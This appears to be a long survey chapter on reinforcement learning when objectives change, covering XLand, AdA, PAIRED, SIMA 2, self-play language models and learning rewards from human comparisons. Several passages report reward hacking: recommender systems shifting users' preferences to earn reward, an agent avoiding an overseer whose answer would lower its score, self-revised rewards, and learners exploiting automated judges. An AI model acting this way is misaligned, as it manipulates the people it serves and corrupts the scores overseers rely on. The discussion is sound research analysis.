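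Run and Ding's July 2026 survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, examines what happens when the task changes while the agent is using its context. More history usually helps in a fixed task, but after a change part of it is misleading, and that part may include the agent's greatest successes. An agent that imitates whatever earned the most reward will then repeat a strategy that no longer works. Age alone is a poor guide to what the agent should ignore, because an old objective can return. Run and Ding call a piece of context valid if using it leads to better decisions now than leaving it out.

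If each history such an agent trains on comes from a single unchanging task, it learns to identify tasks but has no reason to learn that evidence can become outdated. Run and Ding therefore want training data in which useful evidence becomes misleading and the agent benefits from changing its behaviour. To test the trained agent, they propose freezing it and giving it two histories that are identical except that one includes successful episodes from before the change. If the extra episodes make it perform worse, it relies too much on old evidence. Bringing back the first objective later shows whether the agent forgets too much. Average reward can hide both faults, because an agent that excels before a change and fails after it may score as well as one that recovers.

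Treating the objective as a hidden state largely removes the need for a fixed win condition, but only if the agent has trained on a range of objectives that includes the current one or something close to it. Like an agent with successor features, it can't respond properly to a concern missing from its training, such as refugees.

The evidence must also arrive in time and point clearly to one explanation. Run and Ding list delayed and ambiguous feedback among the hard cases. A series of poor results might mean that the government's aims have changed, that the enemy has improved or that the weather was bad, and each calls for a different response. If nobody updates the formula that calculates the reward, the agent gets no evidence of a new aim. For example, if a government decided to seek peace but its planning program still earned points for captured territory, no change detector would pick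 up the new aim, because the rewards would look the same as before.

Adaptive opponents are a problem here, as they are for hindsight replay. An opponent that knew the agent switches only after three failures could change its own behaviour every three steps. Run and Ding deliberately exclude changes caused by other learning agents. Mao and colleagues apply their restart method to a game with an opponent, but assume that the opponent changes its policy slowly.

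### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The table of values for tic-tac-toe would learn its thousandth objective as readily as its first, because its learning rate stays the same. Many current neural networks would learn it more slowly, even when the evidence of a change is clear. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare and colleagues reported that standard deep networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually get worse at learning new ones, until they learn no better than a shallow network. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small share of the network's least-used units to random values.

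Other researchers reset the last few layers of the network, keep its weights small or change its activation functions. Most of them tested these remedies on a single task or on abrupt changes. Chua and colleagues used their robots with changing mass to test whether the remedies also help when change is gradual. Continual backpropagation and resetting the last layer did worse than methods that protect what the network has already learned.

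One of the protective methods, synaptic consolidation, comes from a model of how connections in the brain stabilise. It keeps a chain of copies of the network's weights. Only the first copy learns directly from experience. Each later copy moves more slowly towards its neighbours and pulls them back towards itself, so brief disturbances fade while lasting changes pass down the chain. The best results came from applying this to successor features instead of ordinary value estimates. Chua and colleagues conclude that, under gradual change, the agents suffered mainly from instability and less from a lack of plasticity.

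The two sets of results are compatible, because an agent facing sudden reversals needs to relearn quickly, while one facing slow drift needs to avoid overreacting. But a designer who doesn't know which kind of change to expect has to choose between remedies that work against each other. Loss of plasticity is also good evidence for the weak claim about win conditions, because it shows that particular techniques fail when objectives keep changing, for reasons related to neural networks and not to reward.

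### Agents that revise their own reward

In the work described so far, the reward changes from outside the agent. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) instead let simulated creatures update their own reward functions as they learned, using a method called Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation (RULE). The creatures lived in a simplified ecosystem and faced threats to their survival that required large changes in behaviour.

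The population gave up a behaviour that had become harmful, even though its original reward function encouraged it. It also did more of a beneficial behaviour and responded appropriately to unfamiliar items. Nobody corrected the reward function along the way. A fixed reward would have kept encouraging the harmful behaviour.

RULE shows that behaviour can improve even while the reward changes. But Bailey could tell that it had improved because survival provided a separate standard. A government that revises its war aims may have no such standard. Some revisions are a sensible response to events, while others only make the aims easier to meet, until the actual result counts as a success. A program that revised its own reward could also make it easier to earn, and nobody could tell from its rising score whether it had done so.

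### Objectives that the agent's own actions alter

An agent may also change the objective by influencing the people who hold it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this with a dynamic reward MDP. It adds to the usual state s a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The agent's action affects what happens to both:

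P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten steps, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 when each step is scored by his preferences at the time, and −1,000 when every step is scored by his original preferences.

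Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to maximising the first total, because they receive reward for each click when it happens. Such a system gains by making its users easier to please. It can learn to do this without representing it as a goal, because the way users change is part of the environment it learns to exploit.

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences removes that incentive but gives the system a reason to prevent those preferences from changing. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts, it will show him more of them forever. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A reward model, which predicts people's judgements, can have the same effect if designers train it once and then optimise a system against it for years.

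Including Bob's state of mind in the state lets an agent infer what he wants now and predict what he will want later, but not work out which of those preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues call a task normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The reward values alone can't resolve the ambiguity, because if Bob were a child who hated music lessons and grew to love them, the same values could describe an influence that many people would welcome.

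A related problem arises when an agent learns its objective while it acts. Suppose a planning program doesn't know whether the government wants to restore its border or to overthrow the neighbouring regime, and has to ask a minister. It expects to score 10 points if the aim is to restore the border and 4 if the aim is to overthrow the regime. The defence minister would say "the regime" and the finance minister would say "the border". If the program treats whichever answer it gets as the true objective, it scores more by asking the finance minister, and would give up as many as 6 points to avoid asking the defence minister.

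In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. In an unriggable process, the agent's actions can't shift the objective it will learn on average. An uninfluenceable process meets a stronger condition, which is that the agent only discovers facts its actions can't change. A sealed order written before the war would meet this condition, since the program could open it early or late but not change its contents. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and showed that an agent with a riggable process may choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every objective it considers possible.

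A sealed order works only if the government has made up its mind in advance. Suppose it goes to war to restore its border, and the planning program also decides which reports from the front reach the public. After a year of reports about enemy atrocities, voters demand the overthrow of the enemy regime. The army then regains the border, and the program must recommend either a ceasefire or an advance on the enemy's capital.

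A ceasefire is a complete success under the voters' original preference, but under their later one it abandons people to a murderous regime. One argument for using the original preference is that the program helped produce the later one, and a player shouldn't be able to choose the standard by which others judge it. On the other hand, the atrocities were real, so the voters may simply know more than they did a year ago. These arguments could both be true if the reports were accurate but the program selected them to change people's minds. Even a complete record of what the program did and what voters wanted each month wouldn't settle which preference to use.

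Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, such as a person's initial preferences or their current ones. All eight had flaws. Some rewarded influence that people would probably reject, and others were so cautious that the agent could do nothing in many situations. They suspect that when preferences change, there is no definitive answer to what is optimal. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without first settling the question in theory, and usually do so in ways both sides find acceptable.

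## Training on procedurally generated games

An agent can infer its current objective only if it has trained on similar ones. One way to widen its training is procedural generation, in which a program builds new games from stock parts such as terrain, objects and goals. Designers then don't have to write each game by hand.

DeepMind trained an agent on procedurally generated games on a large scale in 2021, using XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world for two or three players. Game-playing agents of the time could cope with new maps and opponents, but often failed completely if the goal changed. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how a single agent was trained to play games it had never seen.

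### Goals in XLand

An XLand task consists of a world, a game and the other players. The world is a landscape of floors and ramps with movable objects, such as cubes and spheres. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds. The game gives every player a goal, and the other players follow their own policies.

Goals are made of simple conditions, each of which says that one thing is near, on, seeing or holding another. All of them have exact definitions: "near", for example, means at most one metre away. There are 212 conditions, and a goal can also require one to be false. A goal lists one or more options, and the player has to satisfy every condition in at least one of them. If φ is 1 when a condition is true and 0 when it is false, the goal "φ₁ and φ₂, or else φ₃" has the reward

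r = max[min(φ₁, φ₂), φ₃]

The minimum is 1 only if both conditions hold, and the maximum is 1 if either option succeeds. The simulator calculates this reward at each of the 900 steps in a two-minute episode.

Hide and seek needs only one condition. Let φ be 1 when the seeker can see the hider. Then

r(seeker) = φ  and  r(hider) = 1 − φ

Each player's total reward depends on how long its goal is satisfied, not on the final position. If the seeker sees the hider for 300 steps, the seeker's rewards add up to 300 and the hider's to 600. In other games both players can be rewarded at the same time, for instance if both want the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere. With three options of three conditions each, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games.

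The agent sees the world from its own viewpoint and, like the goal-conditioned robot arms, receives its goal as an input. It doesn't see its opponents' goals or its own reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, but while playing, the agent has to judge from the picture whether it has reached its goal.

### Filters, populations and generations

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. DeepMind therefore tested every candidate task before using it. The agent played ten episodes, and so did a control policy that acted at random. The task entered training only if it met three conditions:

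1. The agent seldom achieved a high score, so it still had something to learn.
2. The agent usually beat the random policy by some margin, so its actions made a difference.
3. The random policy scored poorly.

Suppose a score of 450 counts as high, the margin is 2 and the random policy must average less than 5. A game passes if the agent scores about 60 and the random policy about 1. It is too easy if the agent scores 700, and it fails the second test if neither ever scores.

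The best thresholds change as an agent improves, so DeepMind trained a population of agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. The program periodically compared them on a separate set of tasks. If one agent did at least as well as another on several measures and clearly better overall, the program replaced the weaker agent's network, tasks and settings with copies of the stronger one's. It then changed some of the copied settings at random so that the two agents would develop differently.

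This process ran for five generations. The best agent of each generation became an opponent for later ones, and new agents partly imitated it for their first 4 billion steps. The first two generations used a modified reward, which agents earned by reaching their goal and then by undoing it. With the ordinary reward, an agent that has reached its goal can lose points by moving anything, which discourages experimenting. After two generations the agents scored at least once in 91% of test tasks, but they often scored little. The last three generations used the ordinary reward and learned to score more.

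The agents' performance depended heavily on which tasks they trained on. When Stooke and colleagues removed the task filter from a setup similar to the third generation's, performance on the hardest tenth of games fell by about 65%. Replacing the evolving population with eight independent agents reduced performance by about 20%. Every task in these comparisons had a stated goal and an exact score, so a clear objective was not enough for the agents to learn well.

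### Scores without a common scale

Successive versions of AlphaZero could share one rating scale because a win at chess always means the same thing, but in XLand, 300 points might be excellent in one game and poor in another. Stooke and colleagues therefore normalised the agent's score in each game by dividing it by the score of the best mixture of reference agents. They then ranked the games by normalised score instead of averaging the scores, because an average can hide complete failure in some games.

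The test used 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven sets of opponents' policies. Neither the worlds nor the games had appeared in training. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks. It reached at least 82% of the reference score in nine games out of ten, and its median score was 112% of the reference.

These figures are good evidence of breadth, since an agent can't raise its tenth percentile by excelling at a few games. But the 112% is relative to the reference agents, so it doesn't show that the agent played better than a person, or even that it played well. The reference agents included one that never moved, one that acted at random and others trained on simpler versions of XLand. If the best of them scored 100 in a game where perfect play would earn 800, an agent that scored 112 would get a normalised score of 112%. "Some reward" is even easier to achieve,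 because one successful step out of 900 is enough.

The team examined the test tasks in which the agent never obtained any reward and concluded that no human could have solved them either. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a certain floor.

### Games written by hand

The designers also wrote 42 games themselves, including versions of capture the flag, hide and seek, and king of the hill. The final agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900, but it never scored in six of the games. At least one of the six was solvable. In that game, the agent had to lead a player programmed to follow it to a floor of a certain colour, and it could do this after 30 minutes of extra training. The result about humanly solvable tasks therefore holds only for the generated test set.

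The agent failed at first because it never experimented to find out what the other player would do. It also failed to cross a gap, but the failure to experiment matters more for war and politics because governments often have to work out what their rivals want.

The competitive games gave better results. Hide and seek never appeared in training, but later versions of the agent were better at both hiding and seeking than earlier ones. When hiding, the final agent often went up a ramp and stood on the far side of the platform, so that the seeker had to go round. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it learned these skills in other games, where one player's goal might be to see an opponent who was busy with something else.

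They also changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as one that started afresh with the new goal. This was an easy version of the problem, because each goal had a single condition, the other players stood still and the agent received the new goal as an input. The test showed that the agent could switch to a new goal when given one, but not that it could notice an unannounced change.

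### Learning hidden rules within minutes

The 2021 agent had to do well in its first attempt at each game. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) instead tested whether an agent could improve over several attempts. The agent, AdA, played in an extended version of XLand where objects could react with one another. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they came close together, leaving a purple cube. When the designers hid some or all of these rules, the agent had to discover them by experiment. A wrong combination could destroy an object the agent needed.

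During training, AdA attempted each task one to six times, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each trial, but the agent kept its memory. Unlike the 2021 agent, it also received its previous reward as an input, so it could tell which experiments had worked. After training, AdA learned only in context, from what it remembered.

In one test task, AdA first tried different pairs of objects and sometimes reached a dead end. After finding the right pair, it collected and combined the objects more efficiently in later trials. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks.

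The team then compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the human players'. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast each side improved than of who was better. Only people solved a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in XLand. AdA solved some tasks that people could not, probably because these required very precise control.

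The agent's ability to adapt also depended on how it had trained. When it trained with at most six trials, it stopped improving after about thirteen. When Bauer and colleagues raised the maximum to 24 and gave it a longer memory, it kept improving for more than half an hour.

AdA had to discover how its world worked, but it was always given its goal and had no opponents. When it was trained with a second player, the two shared a goal and learned to divide the work. AdA is therefore weaker evidence than the 2021 agent about competitive strategy, but better evidence of fast adaptation.

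### Choosing tasks by regret

AdA's training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. The training program kept an archive of the tasks on which it estimated that AdA was furthest from the best possible performance, and trained AdA on them repeatedly. This worked better than a filter like the one used in 2021, and both worked much better than choosing tasks at random.

The approach builds on *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), which starts from an underspecified environment. This is a simulator with some details left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Filling in these details produces an ordinary task. A program that fills them in at random scatters blocks and hardly ever produces a real maze. If the program is instead rewarded whenever the learner fails, it can wall off the exit.

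Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same mazes. The learner's regret is the second agent's return minus its own. Suppose the learner is still a beginner, and both agents score more for reaching the exit quickly:

| Maze | Learner's return | Second agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Long maze | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
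| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator rewarded when the learner fails chooses the maze with the walled-off exit, while one rewarded for high regret chooses the short maze, which is difficult for the learner but clearly solvable. When the learner's return in the short maze reaches 0.8, the regret there falls to 0 and the long maze becomes the best choice, so the tasks get harder without anyone having to define difficulty.

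In PAIRED, the generator is itself a reinforcement learner. It places the start, the exit and then the walls one by one, and both agents play the finished maze several times. The generator and the second agent earn more when regret is high, and the learner earns more when it is low. Dennis and colleagues proved that if this contest reaches a suitable equilibrium, the learner has a minimax-regret policy, one whose largest regret in any task is as small as possible. Training may not reach such an equilibrium, but PAIRED's learner still did better than the alternatives in two difficult mazes designed by people. It found the exit in 40% and 18% of attempts, compared with 10% and 0% for an agent trained against a generator rewarded for making it fail. An agent trained on random mazes never succeeded in either.

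If some policy succeeds in every task where success is possible, a minimax regret policy will too. This guarantee holds only if the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than both the differences among successes and the differences among failures.

Suppose a government has only two policies for two crises. The cautious policy produces an acceptable settlement, worth 5 points, in both. The aggressive policy produces a triumph in the first crisis and a defeat, worth 1 point, in the second. If a triumph is worth 7 points, the cautious policy has a maximum regret of 7 − 5 = 2, in the first crisis, and the aggressive policy has a maximum regret of 5 − 1 = 4, in the second, so minimax regret favours caution. If a triumph is worth 12 points, the cautious policy's maximum regret rises to 7 and minimax regret favours aggression, even though the cautious policy would avoid defeat.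 The choice depends on how much more a triumph is worth than a settlement, which is the sort of thing people dispute.

### Choosing opponents and ordering tasks

Later methods also searched for opponents that produce high regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, which trains agents for two-player zero-sum games. It keeps a collection of opponents and, for each one, stores the maps on which the learner had the highest regret against it. The learner then practises on the pairs of map and opponent with the highest regret. Choosing maps and opponents separately could miss these pairs, because a map with narrow corridors might be hard only against an opponent that sets ambushes.

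Samvelyan also used regret to find faults in trained agents. The method, MADRID, varied the starting position in a simulated football match to find situations where a top team of agents did much worse than a reference policy. It exposed a range of weaknesses, including one involving the offside rule. Football's clear win condition had not been enough to make these agents reliable.

In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) use the fact that designers often know which tasks are harder. They arrange tasks in a graph, with arrows from each task to slightly harder ones, such as the same maze with another obstacle. Their method, PATH, first follows many random routes through the graph. It moves to a harder task only when the agent's average reward reaches a threshold, and abandons a route if the agent makes too little progress.

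After enough routes have ended, PATH concentrates on tasks where the agent seems to have the most to learn. It estimates regret from how far recent returns exceeded the agent's own predictions, because it has no second agent. When the agent masters one of these tasks, PATH adds several of that task's successors to the training set. In maze tasks and a simulated walking task, agents trained this way did better in new environments than agents trained by random selection or by two earlier regret-based methods.

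Liu and Chen explain why PATH needs both stages. Early in training, regret is high almost everywhere, so it is little help in choosing where to practise, and random routes cover a wider range of tasks. Later, most random routes lead through tasks the agent has already mastered. The method assumes that mastering one task makes the next much easier to learn. This is plausible when the next task is a maze with one more wall, but tasks such as diplomatic crises are harder to put in order.

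### What varied and what did not

The worlds, opponents and goals in XLand varied widely, and AdA's tasks also varied in their hidden rules, so an agent that learned only one game would have done badly. Experiments with robot arms and mazes had already shown that a reward-driven learner doesn't need a single fixed goal, and XLand extended that result to games with opponents.

XLand had no single win condition to provide a common scale, but each game had its own scoring rule, which the designers' program fixed before play began. The goal stayed the same throughout each training episode, the agent always received it, and the simulator could check it exactly. All of these results are therefore compatible with the view that strategic learning requires a fixed rule in each contest.

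Automatic grading was essential to the training method. Before accepting a task, the 2021 filter needed ten episodes from the agent and ten from the random policy, or 40 minutes of play. A human judge would have had to watch all of it to decide whether a single task was worth using, and the agents trained on 700,000 games. (DeepMind's later agent SIMA 2 can instead get its tasks and scores from other AI models.)

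XLand's conditions also concerned only the current state of the world. No game generated from those 212 conditions could have a goal such as reaching a fair settlement.

Selecting tasks by regret raises a further difficulty when people disagree about success. Suppose in a simulated negotiation the learner secures a quick ceasefire, while the second agent holds out longer and obtains war-crimes trials. A judge who cares most about ending the fighting would find no regret, but one who cares most about justice would find a great deal, so they would also disagree about whether the learner should practise that negotiation again.

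## Agents that set and score their own tasks

In XLand, a program written by the designers supplied every goal and an exact score for it. Most environments have no such program. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training agents to play video games, says that open worlds make it unavoidable to ask what the agent should try to do and how to tell whether it is succeeding. Unlike the rules of chess, the rules of Minecraft don't settle either question, since a player can mine, farm, build or just wander about. A foreign ministry is in a similar position on most days, because no rule sets its next task or determines whether the last one succeeded.

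### Novelty and learnability

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new things that are worth learning from. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made this idea precise. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or successive versions of an agent. An observer studies the first t of them and tries to predict artifact number T. If ℓ(t, T) is the expected error of that prediction, the system is open-ended for this observer when it meets two conditions:

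- Novelty: for every later artifact T there is a still later one, T′, that is harder to predict, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: studying more of the series makes a given artifact easier to predict, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. Once the observer has learned the overall statistics of the static, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the pictures may stay surprising, but having seen the earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next, so the learnability condition fails. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) had earlier defined an open-ended process as one that always produces something new from the observer's perspective. Hughes and colleagues say their more precise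 version can exclude noise.

By this definition, a system can be open-ended even with a fixed win condition. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who could then learn from them. A system can also stop being open-ended. AdA, the agent that learned XLand's hidden rules, produced less and less that was new after about a month of training because its tasks and network were too limited.

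The definition requires the artifacts to be useful only to the extent that the observer's measure of error reflects what the observer cares about. A program that kept inventing instructive war plans would qualify even if every plan led to defeat. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems, and that open-ended systems are hard to steer because they often have no well-defined objective to adjust.

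### Curiosity, learning progress and self-chosen goals

An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own learning, not from success at a task. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the original version, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, rewarded an agent for its prediction errors. Such an agent seeks out whatever it can't yet predict.

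Curiosity can produce considerable skill. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a curious agent got through more than 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. But when two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, they learned to keep rallies going. A player trying to win would try to end the rally, so the agents had learned to control the ball but not to pursue the aim of the game.

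Curious agents are also vulnerable to noise. When experimenters put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, the agent took far longer to learn to reach the goal.

The earliest remedy was to reward learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error. If an agent's error in one room drops from 0.8 to 0.5, its reward is 0.3. In front of the television the error doesn't fall, so the agent gets no reward for staying. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared rewarding prediction error with rewarding learning progress on a grid where half the cells showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for error still had an average error of 7.1 on the predictable cells, about the same as the unavoidable error on the random ones. The agent rewarded for progress had reduced its error on the predictable cells to 2.9.

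Learning progress can also guide an agent's choice of goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the word autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate both their goals and their learning signals. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm for such an agent, which favours goals where its competence is changing fastest in either direction. Suppose a robot always succeeds at reaching for a cube and never at lifting one that is nailed down. Its success at stacking cubes has risen from 30% to 45%, and at opening a drawer has fallen from 90% to 70%. The changes are 0, 0, 15 and 20 percentage points, so the robot most often practises opening the drawer, which it is forgetting how to do, followed by stacking.

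In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017), agents that chose goals by learning progress learned nested tool use, in which one tool operates another, without being given it as a target. Agents could learn complex skills faster by practising many kinds of problem than by practising only those skills.

To calculate its progress on a goal, an agent needs a test of whether it has reached that goal. When a robot is handling a cube, a program can supply the test. These agents therefore choose what to practise but still depend on someone else's definition of success.

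### How SIMA 2 trains itself

SIMA 2 uses AI models both to set tasks and to score them. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and it plays three-dimensional video games as a person would, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It first trained on data that came mostly from people playing games, then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. It needed this preparation because ordinary Gemini models succeeded at only 3% to 7% of the tasks in the training games.

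When SIMA 2 enters a new game, it can go on learning without more human demonstrations:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current situation and proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out.
2. The agent attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model, the judge, watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. Its written rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
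4. The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle begins again. The task setter can use the scores to concentrate on skills that need work.

The judge sees only the screen, not the game's internal data. The SIMA Team wrote the judge's rubric by adjusting its wording until the judge's scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of videos. They used only a small set of videos.

The main test was ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. To study improvement separately from task setting, the team first gave the agent a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training on its own attempts, it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than people who had played ASKA for hours.

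SIMA 2 also trained in urban scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates worlds an agent can explore. Its scores rose on nearly all of the training tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had not trained in any natural landscapes. Most of these tasks involved finding the way to something.

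### How far the gains can be trusted

On the fixed tasks in ASKA, the Gemini judge supplied both the training scores and the reported results. If it gave 60 points to any video that ended with smoke over the campfire, the agent could learn to stop there, and its success rate would rise whether or not the fire was out. Learners often exploit automated judges in this way. The comparison with experienced players has the same weakness, since the judge scored their videos too. The judge also deducted points for unnecessary actions, so a person who put out the fire after a short detour could score lower than an agent that went straight to it.

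The judge's agreement with people is somewhat reassuring, but the team measured it on a small set of earlier videos, and an agent that keeps changing may behave in ways those videos did not include. The team could have used either of two better methods to check how much of the improvement on the fixed tasks was real. For ASKA, it had programs that detected success from on-screen text, and had used them to compare SIMA 2 before self-improvement with its predecessor. For several other games, it had five people rate each video.

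The transfer to natural landscapes shows that the agent had not merely memorised the urban worlds. Errors by the judge could still have inflated its scores, because a habit that earns undeserved points in a street may also earn them in a forest.

Progress through ASKA's technology tree, the order in which players can make tools and buildings, is a more independent check. The game's rules determine whether a player has built something, regardless of how leniently the judge scored the agent during training. After training on tasks from the task setter, the agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

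However, people gave the agent its instructions during this check, so it shows that SIMA 2 had learned to carry out the steps, not that it could plan them. People had also told the task setter to concentrate on gathering, crafting, menus and building, because these help a player advance, and the task setter chose individual exercises within those areas. The game's designers had already fixed what counted as advancing.

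Even so, the agent acquired skills that can be confirmed using the game's own rules, without anyone writing a separate test of success for each exercise. This is evidence against the view that reward-driven learning needs an exact rule for every task. The evidence is much weaker for strategy, because a viewer can see within minutes whether a shelter is standing, and nobody in these tests was trying to outwit the agent. SIMA 2 still struggled with combat in its training games, and its team reports that it is also weak at long tasks that require it to verify its goals. The team also suggests that the agent could keep inventing and learning new tasks endlessly, but AdA's plateau is a reason to doubt this until somebody has tried it for much longer.

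### Language models that write their own problems

Language models can also generate their own training problems, and in programming and mathematics a computer can check the answers exactly. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes and solves programming puzzles. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model must then work out a missing part: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself from examples.

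If the model solves a puzzle in a fraction s of its attempts, it earns 1 − s for writing it, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. It earns 0.75 for a puzzle it solves in two attempts out of eight, and 0.125 for one it solves in seven out of eight. Like the choice of mazes by regret, this favours problems that are difficult but possible. Training began with a single program that returned its input. A model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although it had practised only programming.

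A perfect check on answers doesn't ensure that the problems are worth solving, as Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They gave a model 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, which checks every step. A second copy of the model, the Conjecturer, wrote easier practice problems related to the statements still unproved. When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on how often the first copy solved these problems, the Conjecturer learned to write long, convoluted ones. More than 80% had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the original statements. The first copy had more problems to practise on but proved fewer of the original statements.

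Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity. They multiplied the Guide's score by the reward for difficulty, so a hard but messy problem earned little. With the Guide, the practice problems remained similar to the original statements. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more statements than a 671-billion-parameter version that had four attempts at each.

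The Guide contributed little to the number of proofs. The projected final success rate was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and the projections varied by about 1.1%. Showing the Conjecturer the unproved statements mattered more. When the team removed the Guide and also withheld these statements from the Conjecturer, the problems the system wrote itself gave no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. People had supplied the statements, just as they had directed SIMA 2's task setter towards progress in the game.

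Without an exact checker, errors can build up. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues also trained one model to write problems and another to solve them, but took the most common answer among several attempts as correct. Their method raised a small model's average score on mathematics tests by 6.49 points. But as the problems got harder, the share of these most common answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%, according to estimates in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) points out that a faulty checker can harm both the solver, which learns from the wrong scores, and the selection of new problems, which uses the same scores.

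Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, use a learned judge for requests that have no single correct answer, such as requests for advice or an essay. They argue that if the judge never changes, the solver (the model trained to solve problems) stops improving once its answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect. So they also train the judge, on pairs of answers in which they expect one to be better because of how the models produced it. In some pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than one from the model trained to set problems. In others, an answer that a model assembled after splitting the task into parts counts as better than one it wrote in a single attempt.

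This method scored an average of 8.0 points more than competing methods on tasks without a checkable answer and 4.2 points more on tasks with one. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the others got worse after two. But the judge was already a trained reward model at the start, and its later training depends on the assumed rankings being right. Splitting a task into parts probably improves a long factual answer. It may work less well for a peace settlement, because the best terms on borders, refugees and trade, each worked out separately, may be impossible to combine. A judge trained on such pairs would still learn to rank the assembled plan higher.

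## Learning the objective from human judgements

J-Zero's judge began as a reward model, which learns to predict people's judgements, including ones they couldn't state as a rule. For example, almost anyone can watch two backflips and pick the better one, even though few people could write a formula for a good backflip.

### From comparisons to rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, describes how to train an agent on such choices. Its steps run side by side:

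1. The agent acts, and the program cuts recordings of its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or answers that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. The program adjusts the reward model, a neural network, so that its rewards predict the person's choices.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards. Its new behaviour supplies clips for the next comparisons.

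The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model to get from choices to numbers. If rᵢ is the total predicted reward of clip i, the probability that a person prefers it to clip j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(rⱼ − rᵢ))

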